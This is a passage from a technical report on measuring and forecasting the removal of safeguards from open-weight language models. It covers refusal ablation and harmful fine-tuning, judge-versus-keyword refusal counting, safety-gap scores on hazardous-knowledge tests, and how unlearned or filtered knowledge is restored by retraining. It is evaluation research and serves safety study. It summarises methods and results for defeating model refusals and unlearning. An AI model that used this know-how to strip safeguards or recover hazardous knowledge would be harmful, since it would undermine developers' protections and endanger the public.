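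In a forecast, the effect of a defence depends on the cheapest method that remains. Suppose ablation costs $10, fine-tuning costs $100, and either removes enough refusals to meet the pass mark. A defence that raises the cost of ablation to $1,000 raises the minimum cost from $10 to only $100. In a forecast restricted to weight editing without training, the same defence would raise the minimum from $10 to $1,000, unless another edit bypasses it.

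## Measuring what was removed and what was damaged

The refusal rates in the previous sections all depend on the method used to identify refusals. Different methods can give rates that differ by more than the margin that decides a forecast, especially for modified models.

### Counting refusals

The simplest way to count refusals is to search each reply for stock phrases such as "I cannot". The main alternative is a judge, a model that reads the request and the reply and labels the reply. Young applied both methods to the same replies, using 33 phrases and a judge called WildGuard from the Allen Institute. On ten unmodified models, the two methods gave similar refusal rates, 82.8% by keyword and 80.2% by judge. On eight community releases, keyword matching gave 22.9% and the judge 6.4%. The average for these releases would therefore meet a forecast of at most 10% refusals only if the judge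 were used.

Two methods can also produce similar totals while disagreeing about individual replies. Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how much they agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the labels would match if each method assigned them at random but kept its overall refusal rate. For the unmodified models it is 0.828 × 0.802 + 0.172 × 0.198 ≈ 0.698. The methods agreed on 91.7% of replies, so κ is (0.917 − 0.698)/(1 − 0.698) ≈ 0.73, on a scale where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

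The κ values below are Young's, and the agreement figures follow from the study's rounded results.

| Models | Refusals by keyword | Refusals by judge | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 originals | 82.8% | 80.2% | 91.7% | 69.8% | 0.73 |
| 42 edited by Young | 39.9% | 31.5% | 71.7% | 53.7% | 0.39 |
| 8 community releases | 22.9% | 6.4% | 78.6% | 73.6% | 0.18 |

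The methods agreed on more replies from the community releases than from Young's own edits, but κ was lower. Nearly all of the community models' replies were compliant, so chance alone would produce high agreement. A low κ can exaggerate disagreement when one label is rare. The disagreement here is still large, because keyword matching flagged 1,475 replies that the judge did not, while the reverse happened 192 times.

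Disclaimers explain much of the difference. An edited model may answer a request in full and then add a warning that contains one of the phrases. Keyword matching found 17.7 percentage points more refusals than the judge did among replies from Young's edited models that reached the 512-token limit, but 1.2 points fewer among shorter replies. Searching only the first 100 tokens brought the overall averages within half a point of each other, but the two methods still differed by an average of 7.0 points per model, with keyword matching finding more refusals in some models and fewer in others.

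Young had no human labels, so the study can't show which method was right. In an earlier study that Young cites, agreement with human labels was κ = 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for judges trained for the task. These results favour judges over keyword matching, but that study didn't use edited models. A second judge agreed closely with WildGuard on Young's edited models (κ = 0.82), although two judges can make the same mistakes.

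For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj sorted 300 randomly chosen replies into six categories by hand, then had five models judge the same replies to compare their labels with his. On the simpler question of whether a reply complied, Meta's Llama 3.3 matched his labels 68.3% of the time, a DeepSeek model 89.0%, gpt-oss-120b 94.3%, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet 97.3% and GPT-5 99.7%. The choice of judge matters, since a study that used Llama 3.3 would have mislabelled almost a third of the replies.

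The weakness of this check is that the only annotator was Sokhansanj, who also wrote the study. GPT-5 matched his labels on 99.3% of replies even across all six categories, so it applied the categories almost exactly as he did. Another person might draw the line between partial compliance and refusal somewhere else. A second annotator who hadn't seen his labels would have shown how much the result depends on one person's judgement.

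If an evaluator knows how often a judge makes mistakes, a standard formula corrects for them:

true refusal rate = (measured rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

Here f is the share of non-refusals that the judge wrongly calls refusals, and m is the share of refusals that it misses. Suppose the measured rate is 12%, f is 5% and m is 10%. The true rate is then 0.07/0.85, or about 8.2%, so the model passes a 10% limit that it seemed to fail. Both error rates should be estimated from the modified model's own replies, because a judge may classify ordinary refusals accurately but make mistakes on long answers with disclaimers. For each pair of models, Young recommends that people label about 100 replies on which the automatic methods disagree and 50 on which they agree.

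Nonsense replies need their own category because studies count them differently. Young counts empty or repetitive replies as not refused, while Sokhansanj counts nonsense as non-compliance. A badly broken model could therefore have a refusal rate of zero in Young's study and a compliance rate of zero in Sokhansanj's. Such replies were rare in both studies, but an evaluator can't assume they will be rare in the next model.

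### Test requests that the maker hasn't used

People who edit models often try many versions on a list of harmful requests and keep the one that refuses least, so its score on that list is partly luck. Suppose someone tests 100 edits, each with a true refusal rate of 10%, on 100 requests. If the scores vary independently, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 3%, but that edit would still refuse about 10% of new requests. The problem can be worse with fine-tuning, because the model may have been trained on answers to the test requests.

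The model card of one public edit of Qwen3.8-27B reports no refusals on the 100 requests used to develop the edit, but the same model refused 26.4% of the 972 new requests in Young's test. The model card's figure comes from keyword matching and Young's from a judge, so testing on the development requests may not explain the whole difference. But scores on development requests were also an unreliable guide in Young's own experiments, where the editing method with the fewest refusals on those requests was also the best on new ones in only 7 of 12 comparisons.

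Young compared the 972 test requests with all 520 harmful requests in the collection used for editing, and found that 36 were identical to one in the collection and eight were nearly identical. Young reported results with and without these 44. Two small differences between older and newer models were no longer statistically significant without them. But comparing wording can miss paraphrases, and makers of community models may not disclose which requests they used.

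Once an evaluator publishes new requests, as Sokhansanj did, they are no longer new. A forecaster can instead publish a checksum of the list of requests at the start and keep the list itself private until the deadline. Anyone can then confirm that the list didn't change.

Overlap can distort the original model's score as well. A developer may train a new model to refuse the requests in well-known public tests, which would raise its refusal rate on those tests but not necessarily on others. All four public sets that Young used came out before any of the tested models, so this could have affected every model. Using requests from several sources, including some written after the original model's release, makes this distortion easier to spot.

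### Repeating the measurement

Editing and fine-tuning software makes random choices, which depend on a starting number called a seed. Young used a second seed to repeat ten of the searches for an edit, covering five methods on two small Qwen models. The refusal rate changed in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and a maximum of 25.2. After the optimisation-based edit, the newer model refused 14.2 points more often than the older one with the first seed, but equally often with the second.

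From these pairs, Young estimated that the refusal rate from a single run has a standard deviation of 9.2 points. For the difference between two single runs, that becomes 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points. With one run of each, two models or methods would therefore have to differ by roughly 26 points for the difference to be convincing. Narrowing the 95% margin to 10 points would take about seven runs of each, since 1.96 × 9.2 × √(2/7) ≈ 9.6. These figures assume that larger models vary as much as these small ones, which nobody has checked. Three of the repeat runs used a different batch size, and without them the estimated standard deviation for a single run falls to 7.2 points.

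The effects of fine-tuning also vary with the random seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small Llama and Mistral models on harmless instructions. They used five seeds for each combination of model and data and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data, which gave 150 fine-tuned versions. They tested these on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, Llama models that differed only in seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. Every combination of model and data still became substantially more compliant than its starting model, so the direction of the effect was much more reliable than its size.

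Some of the variation comes from the test itself. Chat software usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. When Fraser and colleagues tested a single fine-tuned model five times at a temperature of 0.7, its score varied between tests, generally by more than the starting model's did. Llama models were also more compliant on average at that temperature than at zero, while Mistral models showed no clear difference.

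The seed used to make a downloaded model is already fixed, so an evaluator can find out whether that model passes a test by repeating the test, without retraining the model. More seeds are needed to support a claim about a method, such as "this kind of edit usually brings refusals below 10%", or a claim that one original model is harder to edit than another.

A forecast should also include the number of attempts per request. If a model complies with a request 20% of the time, someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one compliant reply (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). Young's test used a single reply at temperature zero, which suits comparisons between models but can underestimate a persistent user's chance of getting a compliant reply.

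### Compliance and competence

Young ran a separate classifier on the larger edited models' replies to see how often compliance was harmful. Among the replies that WildGuard hadn't classified as refusals, this classifier labelled 75.1% as harmful, while WildGuard's own harm label applied to 55.8%. Many replies were cut off at the length limit, so some of the others might have become harmful if they had continued. But some compliance is harmless. Fraser and colleagues describe a fine-tuned Llama model that technically fulfilled a request for hate speech with an essentially innocuous reply.

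Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine compliance and knowledge in one score. They work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and define the score as follows:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

A model's score is its accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects multiplied by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. The safety gap is the score after someone removes the safeguards minus the score before. Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly and complies with 5% of the requests, and that after someone removes its refusals, the figures are 68% and 95%. The score rises from 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 to 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646 despite the small loss of accuracy, so the safety gap is 0.611.

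Accuracy is measured on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions aren't dangerous in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The toolkit also takes as the answer whichever of the four letters the model assigns the highest probability, so even a model that would have refused gets a score. Compliance is measured on a separate set of open-ended dangerous requests, and a judge labels the replies.

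Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models by ablation or by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. The table gives biology scores calculated from their rounded results.

| Model | Original | Ablated | Gap after ablation | Fine-tuned | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
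| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 0.03 | not tested | – | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The safety gap generally widens as models get larger, as Dombrowski and colleagues conclude, but it doesn't grow steadily. The gap is smaller for the 70-billion-weight Llama than for the 8-billion-weight one, because the larger model's original version already complied with 18% of the dangerous biology requests. Among the Qwen models, the gap stops growing after 32 billion weights.

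A wider gap can also reflect a safer original model rather than a more dangerous modified one. Between the 1.5-billion and 32-billion-weight Qwen models, the gap after ablation grew by 0.55. More than half of this came from better refusals in the larger original, which lowered its score from 0.50 to 0.16. The ablated model's score rose by only 0.21. A forecast of the harm a modified model could do should therefore use its score after ablation. The gap better measures how much the safeguards had been preventing.

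The score is a rough proxy. Guessing gets a quarter of four-choice questions right, so a model that knew nothing but always complied would score about 0.25. Multiplying average compliance by average accuracy also doesn't show how often the two coincide. If a model complies with half of all requests and can answer half correctly, the product is 0.25. But the share it both complies with and answers correctly could be anything from zero, if it complies only with requests it can't answer correctly, to 0.5, if it complies only with those it can. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their score will be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in WMDP. A multiple-choice test also can't show whether a model could guide someone through a long practical task.

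### Damage to general ability

Multiple-choice accuracy can also miss damage that is obvious in ordinary writing. Dombrowski and colleagues asked their models 100 harmless trivia questions and had a judge rate the replies. The 8-billion-weight Llama scored 93% before any change, 92% after ablation and only 70% after fine-tuning on the harmful examples. Its WMDP accuracy in biology stayed between 73% and 74% throughout. In the published training examples, the assistant cheerfully agrees to help and then asks for more details, which would spoil an answer to a trivia question. That habit can't explain the whole drop, because fine-tuning on harmless examples also lowered the ratings.

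Young tested edited models on five benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming. Across the 42 main edits, the average score changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points. An average can hide a large loss in one skill. One edited version of OLMo-2-32B lost 13.2 points on a programming test, so a forecast that the loss would be at most 5 points would be right about the average but wrong about that test. A separate edit of Gemma-4-31B, which Young had corrected for the model's rescaling step, lowered the average by 21.4 points and the score on another programming test by 53.0. Changes of 1 or 2 points on a single benchmark are within the noise.

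Both large losses came from edits that had satisfied the search's limit on changes to the model's first word. Across Young's modified models, the size of that first-word change had almost no correlation with the loss of ability (−0.03). A measure covering whole replies did better, with a correlation of −0.48. It takes the original model's answers to harmless requests and calculates how much less probable they have become:

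divergence = average over tokens of [ln p_original − ln p_edited]

A divergence of 0.1 means the edited model gives each token of the original's answers about 10% less probability on average, since e^−0.1 ≈ 0.90. The main edits had divergences from 0.004 to 0.279. Even this measure is only a moderate guide to lost ability, so it can't replace the benchmarks.

Some side effects are improvements. Young also gave the models 350 harmless requests, many of which resemble harmful ones, and needless refusals fell significantly after 41 of the 42 edits. An evaluator should report needless refusals separately, because a user may value an edit for reducing them, whatever its effect on harmful requests.

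### Changes in unrelated behaviour

An edit can also change how a model makes decisions without making it less capable. In July 2026, Fafuła tested this with a task that has no obvious connection to refusal. A Gemma 4 model, a Qwen3 model and an ablated version of each predicted whether 60 stocks on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. Every model received the same news and analysis and made each prediction five times, for a total of 5,400 predictions per model. The original models never refused, so there were no refusals for the edit to remove.

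The ablated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its original (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the ablated Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). Fafuła had predicted this shift towards optimism before collecting the data. A rising market doesn't explain it, because both versions of each model saw the same information and the difference also appeared in weeks when the market fell. The ablated models were no better at forecasting than the originals.

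On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence fell by 0.008 in the ablated Gemma and rose by 0.109 in the ablated Qwen. Both ablated models used fewer words expressing uncertainty when they explained what might be wrong with their predictions. Fafuła chose the list of such words after seeing the data, so this finding is weaker than the one about optimism.

The results show that these two ablated models differ from their originals in more than refusal, but one person made both edits and the study used a single task, in Polish, with one prompt, so we can't conclude that ablation makes models optimistic in general. Fafuła notes that the models may have become more positive about everything, not just stocks. The study also didn't compare them with models given an edit of similar size along an unrelated direction, so we can't tell whether the change came from removing refusal or from disturbing the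 weights at all. That distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants to study refusal by comparing an ablated model with its original, but hardly at all to someone who plans to use the model.

### What to ask for

Someone who reads that a public model has lost its refusals should look for these results, for both the modified model and its exact original:

- rates of refusal, compliance and nonsense on several hundred requests that the maker is unlikely to have used, drawn from more than one source
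- labels from at least two judges, and a check by people who can't see the judges' labels
- a repeat of the test, and several seeds if the claim is about a method and not a single model
- evidence that the compliant answers are correct and usable
- separate scores for the main skills, including ordinary written answers, and the rate of needless refusals
- at least one task that has nothing to do with refusal

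Some claims need only part of the list. The refusal results, the checks on their labels and the ability scores are enough to show that someone can remove a model's refusals without badly damaging its abilities. A claim that the modified model is dangerous also needs evidence about the quality of its harmful answers, the measurement that public model cards are least able to provide.

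## Restoring knowledge that was unlearned or never taught

A model without refusals can still only give answers it knows. Some developers therefore try to keep models from having certain knowledge, either by making a trained model unlearn it or by leaving the relevant text out of pretraining. It is harder to tell whether outsiders have restored knowledge than whether they have removed refusals, because a test score rises whether further training brings out suppressed knowledge or teaches it from scratch.

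### Two ways to unlearn

One family of methods trains the model against the target text. Ordinary training raises the probability p of each token, which lowers the error, −ln p. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, raises the error instead. This error has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when p is one in a hundred and 13.8 when p is one in a million, so the algorithm keeps pushing long after the model has stopped producing the text, and often ruins its other writing too. Developers usually add ordinary training on text that they want the model to keep:

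loss = −(error on text to forget) + α × (error on text to keep)

Here α sets how strongly the training protects everything else. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) presents a newer method that stops training against a token once the model's prediction of it is uncertain enough. A gentler variant trains the model towards a replacement instead of away from the original. Eldan and Russinovich at Microsoft used it in 2023 to make a version of Llama 2 forget Harry Potter. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), the method replaces names in the text with unrelated ones, so that the model learns to produce something ordinary where it would have produced "Hogwarts".

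The other family scrambles the model's internal activations. The best-known method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It picks a random direction u at the start and trains the model to produce activations pointing that way whenever it reads text on the unwanted subject:

loss = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(keep) − h₀(keep)‖²

Here, h is the activation in the model being trained, h₀ is the activation in the original, and c is a large number. The first term replaces the useful signal with noise, and the second keeps activations on other text where they were. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied a close relative of RMU to Zephyr-7B, a public chat model. Its score on the hazardous-knowledge test WMDP fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give, while its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%.

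### The recovered share and its control

To run a relearning test, an evaluator scores the original and unlearned models on the target subject, trains the unlearned model further, and scores it again. All the scores should come from models at the same numerical precision, because rounding the weights can bring back some unlearned knowledge by itself. The result is the recovered share:

recovered share = (relearned − unlearned) / (original − unlearned)

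Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the rules of cricket. The original scores 64% on a quiz, and the unlearned model scores 30%. After further training on articles about cricket, the unlearned model scores 58%. It has recovered 28 of the 34 percentage points it lost, or 82%.

Some of those 28 points may come from new learning from the articles rather than recovery. To find out how many, the evaluator gives the same training to a control, a model that had never been taught the rules. Suppose the control also starts at 30% and rises to 40%. The training then adds 10 points without any recovery, so only 18 of the 28 points count as recovery, and the recovered share falls to 18/34, or 53%.

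The 53% is a conservative estimate, because the 34 points in the denominator include 10 that any model could gain from the articles. Dividing instead by the gap between the original and the trained control gives 18/24, or 75%. A forecaster should choose one denominator beforehand and use a long quiz, because with 314 questions, sampling error in the relearned and control scores alone would give the 53% a range of about 30% to 76%.

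A control's score can rise even if the training text contains no correct answers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%. They also trained models on biology documents deliberately rewritten with false facts, and the models' scores often went up. They suspect the documents made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions.

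Comparing a relearned model with one that was never taught the material can change the conclusion. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested image classifiers that had been made to forget one type of object. On the TinyImageNet dataset, one relearning method raised an unlearned classifier's accuracy on the forgotten type from about 1% to 77%, but it raised the accuracy of a classifier that had never seen that type from zero to 85%. The 77% is therefore not evidence, by itself, that the first classifier had kept anything. In tests of image generators, *UNO* (2025) found that unlearned models regained less than a never-taught control gained on handwritten digits, but more than the control gained on photographs of faces. Those results come from single runs.

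Controls for language models are expensive because they require pretraining a second model without the subject. Researchers usually avoid this by fine-tuning a model on invented facts, making it unlearn some of them, and using as the control a copy that was never trained on the unlearned facts. O'Brien's team has also published a set of matching models, some pretrained with a subject and some without, which other researchers can use as controls.

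### Recovering facts that the training text leaves out

Researchers can also rule out teaching by keeping the answers out of the relearning text. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) did this with Harry Potter. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on the novels and related material, then made it unlearn them with Microsoft's method. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". They then trained it on passages from the same material, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger", and the model again answered "Hermione Granger".

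TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, gave the same kind of result. After training on questions that never mentioned a particular book, an unlearned model could name that book again. This is strong evidence of recovery even without a control, because the model could not have guessed the title of an invented book.

In both experiments, relearning recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder. More relearning didn't always help, and on TOFU, success fell after about 40 training steps. An evaluator who tested only the final model could therefore miss an earlier recovery.

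Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used a stricter design. They count a fact as removed only if the final weights would have been the same had the fact been different. For example, the weights should be the same as if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. They collected facts that are hard to infer from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and made an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Learning when one event happened gives almost no help in working out when another did, so a good score on the remaining facts must come from knowledge already in the weights.

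Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods (RMU, a form of gradient ascent, and training on wrong answers) and kept only versions that had lost little general ability. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88%. They calculate this rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original's accuracy after the same retraining. Unlike the recovered share defined above, it doesn't subtract a starting score. In the cricket example, a model that guessed every answer and scored 25% would have a recovery rate of 39% if retraining left the original at 64%. A rate of 88% would mean a relearned score of about 56% and a recovered share of 77%, which is still most of what the unlearning had removed.

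One set of facts allowed a true control because it consisted of randomly generated names and birth years, which no model could know without being taught. A Llama model that had never seen the list was given the same retraining on some of the facts and tested on the others. Its best score across many attempts was 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, so retraining on some facts taught it very little about the others.

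The birth years also behaved differently from pretrained facts. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, which is close to the control's level if the original scored near 100%. Only RMU left most of this information recoverable. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is shallow and easy to undo. If so, experiments with invented facts, including those based on TOFU, may make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge learned in pretraining.

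### How much recovery depends on the forgotten text

The most obvious way to restore unlearned knowledge is to train the model on the forgotten text again. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) made Yi, a 6-billion-weight model, unlearn a collection of scientific abstracts and computer code. One method cut its accuracy on this material from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the settings. A single training pass over the forgotten material raised accuracy to about 77%, recovering roughly 76% to 85% of what was lost. But that pass included everything the model was supposed to have forgotten, so without a control model that was never taught the material, some of the gain could be new learning.

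Xu and colleagues also compared sources of training text. Training on the forgotten material restored performance with the fewest examples, while text from the same field and unrelated text required more.

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with a control, using TOFU and a 1-billion-weight Llama model. The extraction scores below measure how readily a model reproduces the forgotten answers. The training text came from the authors the model was meant to keep, the forgotten authors, or both.

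| Model | General ability before relearning | Extraction score before | After text on kept authors | After text on forgotten authors | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught the forgotten authors | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Unlearned with RMU | 0.561 | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Unlearned with gradient ascent | 0.199 | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| Unlearned by deleting selected weights | 0.384 | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.104 |

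The control hardly changed, even after training on the forgotten authors, so this brief training taught almost nothing. The RMU model's score rose by 0.637 after both kinds of text, so nearly all of that must be recovery, and text on the kept authors helped about as much as text on the forgotten ones. The model unlearned by gradient ascent was badly damaged, and it recovered more from text on the kept authors, perhaps because that text did more to repair its general ability.

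Further training can also restore unlearned knowledge that came from pretraining. Chen and colleagues applied the unlearning method RMU to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, reducing its score on a public test of cybersecurity knowledge from 58.3% to 47.9%. Training the model on material it was meant to retain then raised the score to 55.2%, recovering 70% of the loss. The same training changed the score of the original model, before unlearning, by only 0.2 points.

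When the training text doesn't include the forgotten text, its topic seems to matter less for reviving unlearned answers than an earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested. In BLUR, text about Harry Potter revived more Harry Potter answers than filler text did. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that BLUR's larger datasets had also received more training steps. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the best result along the way, the advantage mostly disappeared, and even "Lorem ipsum" filler brought back about as many Harry Potter answers as text about Harry Potter. Their score counts words shared with the original model's answers, so some of this gain could come from the model writing normally again rather than recovering knowledge.

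Yoon and colleagues argue that the form of the retraining sentences affects recovery more than their topic. They made a model forget the full names of some TOFU authors, then retrained it on either of two sets of questions. The first set asked for other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces. The second asked for the full names of different authors. When the names had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set restored none of them, while the second restored them quickly. This is probably because gradient ascent had mainly taught the model not to answer questions phrased as requests for full names. The researchers reduced recovery by rewording the target questions in many ways before unlearning.

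Ordinary fine-tuning can undo unlearning by accident, as it can undo refusals. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes a model that had unlearned a set of news articles and become worse at answering questions. When its developers gave it general instruction training to repair this, it also regained knowledge of the articles, although the training data was unlikely to contain any of them.

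Training on unrelated text doesn't always restore unlearned knowledge so well. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduces a method that resisted training on general encyclopaedia articles better than competing methods, but training on documents about a related subject undid the unlearning. None of the methods in that study withstood fine-tuning in general. Only a company that keeps its weights private can reapply the unlearning after each round of fine-tuning.

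Two studies help explain why recovery is so easy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that unlearning mostly alters the strongest patterns in a model's activations and leaves the weaker ones nearly untouched. Later training quickly restores the strong patterns. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tracked the weights of networks that had learned simple logical clauses. During unrelated fine-tuning, the weights moved almost entirely along the same line as they had during unlearning, which would be very unlikely if they were drifting at random.

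### Resistance that is only damage

A model that answers every question with gibberish will do badly on the forgotten subject before and after relearning, so its recovered share will be close to zero, but the model will also be nearly useless. Xu and colleagues saw this kind of collapse when they had models unlearn many things in succession. Performance on the forgotten and the retained material fell together, and later training restored both in some cases and neither in others. They found it exceptionally hard to make a model permanently lose only the target knowledge.

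Chen and colleagues tested whether a model becomes more resistant to relearning the further unlearning moves its weights. Their comparison models included some that they had only damaged with random noise. The noise had moved the weights a long way, so these models scored as highly resistant on the distance measure. The weight-deletion method in the table above resisted relearning best, but its general ability started much lower than the control's (0.384 against 0.596) and recovered only to 0.463, so part of its resistance may be due to damage.

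The damage can be hard to see because it is greatest close to the target subject. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. After RMU, an 8-billion-weight Llama model's perplexity was unchanged on general text, but rose about 10,000-fold on the forgotten material and about 100-fold on permitted material from the same fields. A general ability test would have missed the damage to the permitted material.

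A careful relearning test therefore reports general ability and knowledge of neighbouring subjects at every stage. It can also compare models whose general knowledge is equally weak. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) made this comparison for a method meant to confine unwanted knowledge to particular weights, so that a developer can later remove those weights. The resulting model had slightly worse general knowledge than models pretrained on filtered text, which might have explained why it relearned slowly. When the comparison models started with equally weak general knowledge, it still resisted relearning for about as long as a model pretrained on lightly filtered text.

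### Keeping the knowledge out of pretraining

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, a developer may do better to leave it out of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed biology documents that could help someone make weapons. They flagged documents using a list of keywords, and in one version they then used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce the models' general ability.

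The researchers then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected after pretraining. Training on encyclopaedia articles left the filtered models' scores on the removed subject unchanged, but quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations much as RMU does. These results are consistent with the knowledge being absent from the filtered models and only suppressed in the others.

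A person can also supply missing facts in the prompt, without any training. When O'Brien's team gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a helpful passage. A forecast about restored knowledge should specify whether the test is open-book, because a model that needs the answer in its prompt may add little to what its user could already read.

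*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found the same ranking on medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but a smaller advantage for filtering whole documents. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a model with 1.8 billion weights whose developers had filtered out whole documents needed 1.5 times as much medical text as one unlearned with RMU. A model whose developers had removed individual medical words and phrases needed 13 times as much as the RMU model.

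Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also trained models on filtered text, but to actively suppress medical knowledge, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents the filter had removed after every 50 ordinary training steps. The table gives results for models with about 1 billion weights. A positive change in error means the model did worse than an unfiltered one.

| Method | Medical tokens needed to catch up with the unfiltered model | Change in error on general text | Change in error on biology questions |
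|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.59 |

With suppression, restoring the knowledge took about 20 times as much text as with document filtering alone, but only 3 times as much in the smallest models, so the advantage seems to grow with model size. Suppression also harmed knowledge of biology less than RMU or token filtering did. However, 2 million tokens is roughly the length of 17 novels, or about 0.01% of the pretraining data. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the medical training well beyond 2 million tokens, the suppressed model lost its advantage over token filtering on medical questions, though it stayed ahead of document filtering.

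O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted relearning for 305 million tokens of training, but Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model did so for only 0.1 million. Much of the gap is probably due to different tests of whether knowledge had been restored. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, and a model can improve at that by picking up their vocabulary and style before it learns many facts. The models also differ in size and subject. A forecast that "filtered knowledge will take at least 100 million tokens to restore" could be right on one measure and wrong on the other.

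### What the public has restored

Almost all the evidence on relearning comes from researchers, who mostly tested models they had made unlearn something themselves. A few tested public checkpoints, the best known of which is Microsoft's model trained to forget Harry Potter. Lynch and colleagues (2024) got supposedly forgotten information out of it in several ways, including by changing the format of the questions. They also retrained it on the first three novels, but Hu and colleagues point out that those books directly answer some of the test questions, so the result doesn't separate recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge. Deeb and Roger ran their own test on the public Zephyr checkpoint released with the unlearning method RMU, and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

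These results are as much evidence of reachability as a hobbyist's would be, but we can infer little from them about how often the public will restore unlearned knowledge. Hobbyists have hardly any reason to restore these models because the originals are also public. For example, anyone who wants a version of Llama 2 that knows Harry Potter can download the original. The incentive would be much stronger if a developer released a capable model only in its unlearned form, so the scarcity of community examples is poor evidence about what would happen in that case.

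Morris's modified gpt-oss-20b is the best-documented case of an outsider trying to reverse a developer's later training. According to VentureBeat, he chose his method after talking to OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and altered only three of the model's layers. The model card, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, describes the result as a research prototype.

Morris was undoing gpt-oss's instruction and safety training, not unlearning, so his fine-tune isn't a case of relearning. He also had no copy of OpenAI's base model to compare with, so the recovered share can't be calculated. If OpenAI's pretraining filter kept some biosecurity knowledge out of gpt-oss, undoing the later training can't restore it, because the base model never had it either.

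## Confounds and the comparisons that reduce them

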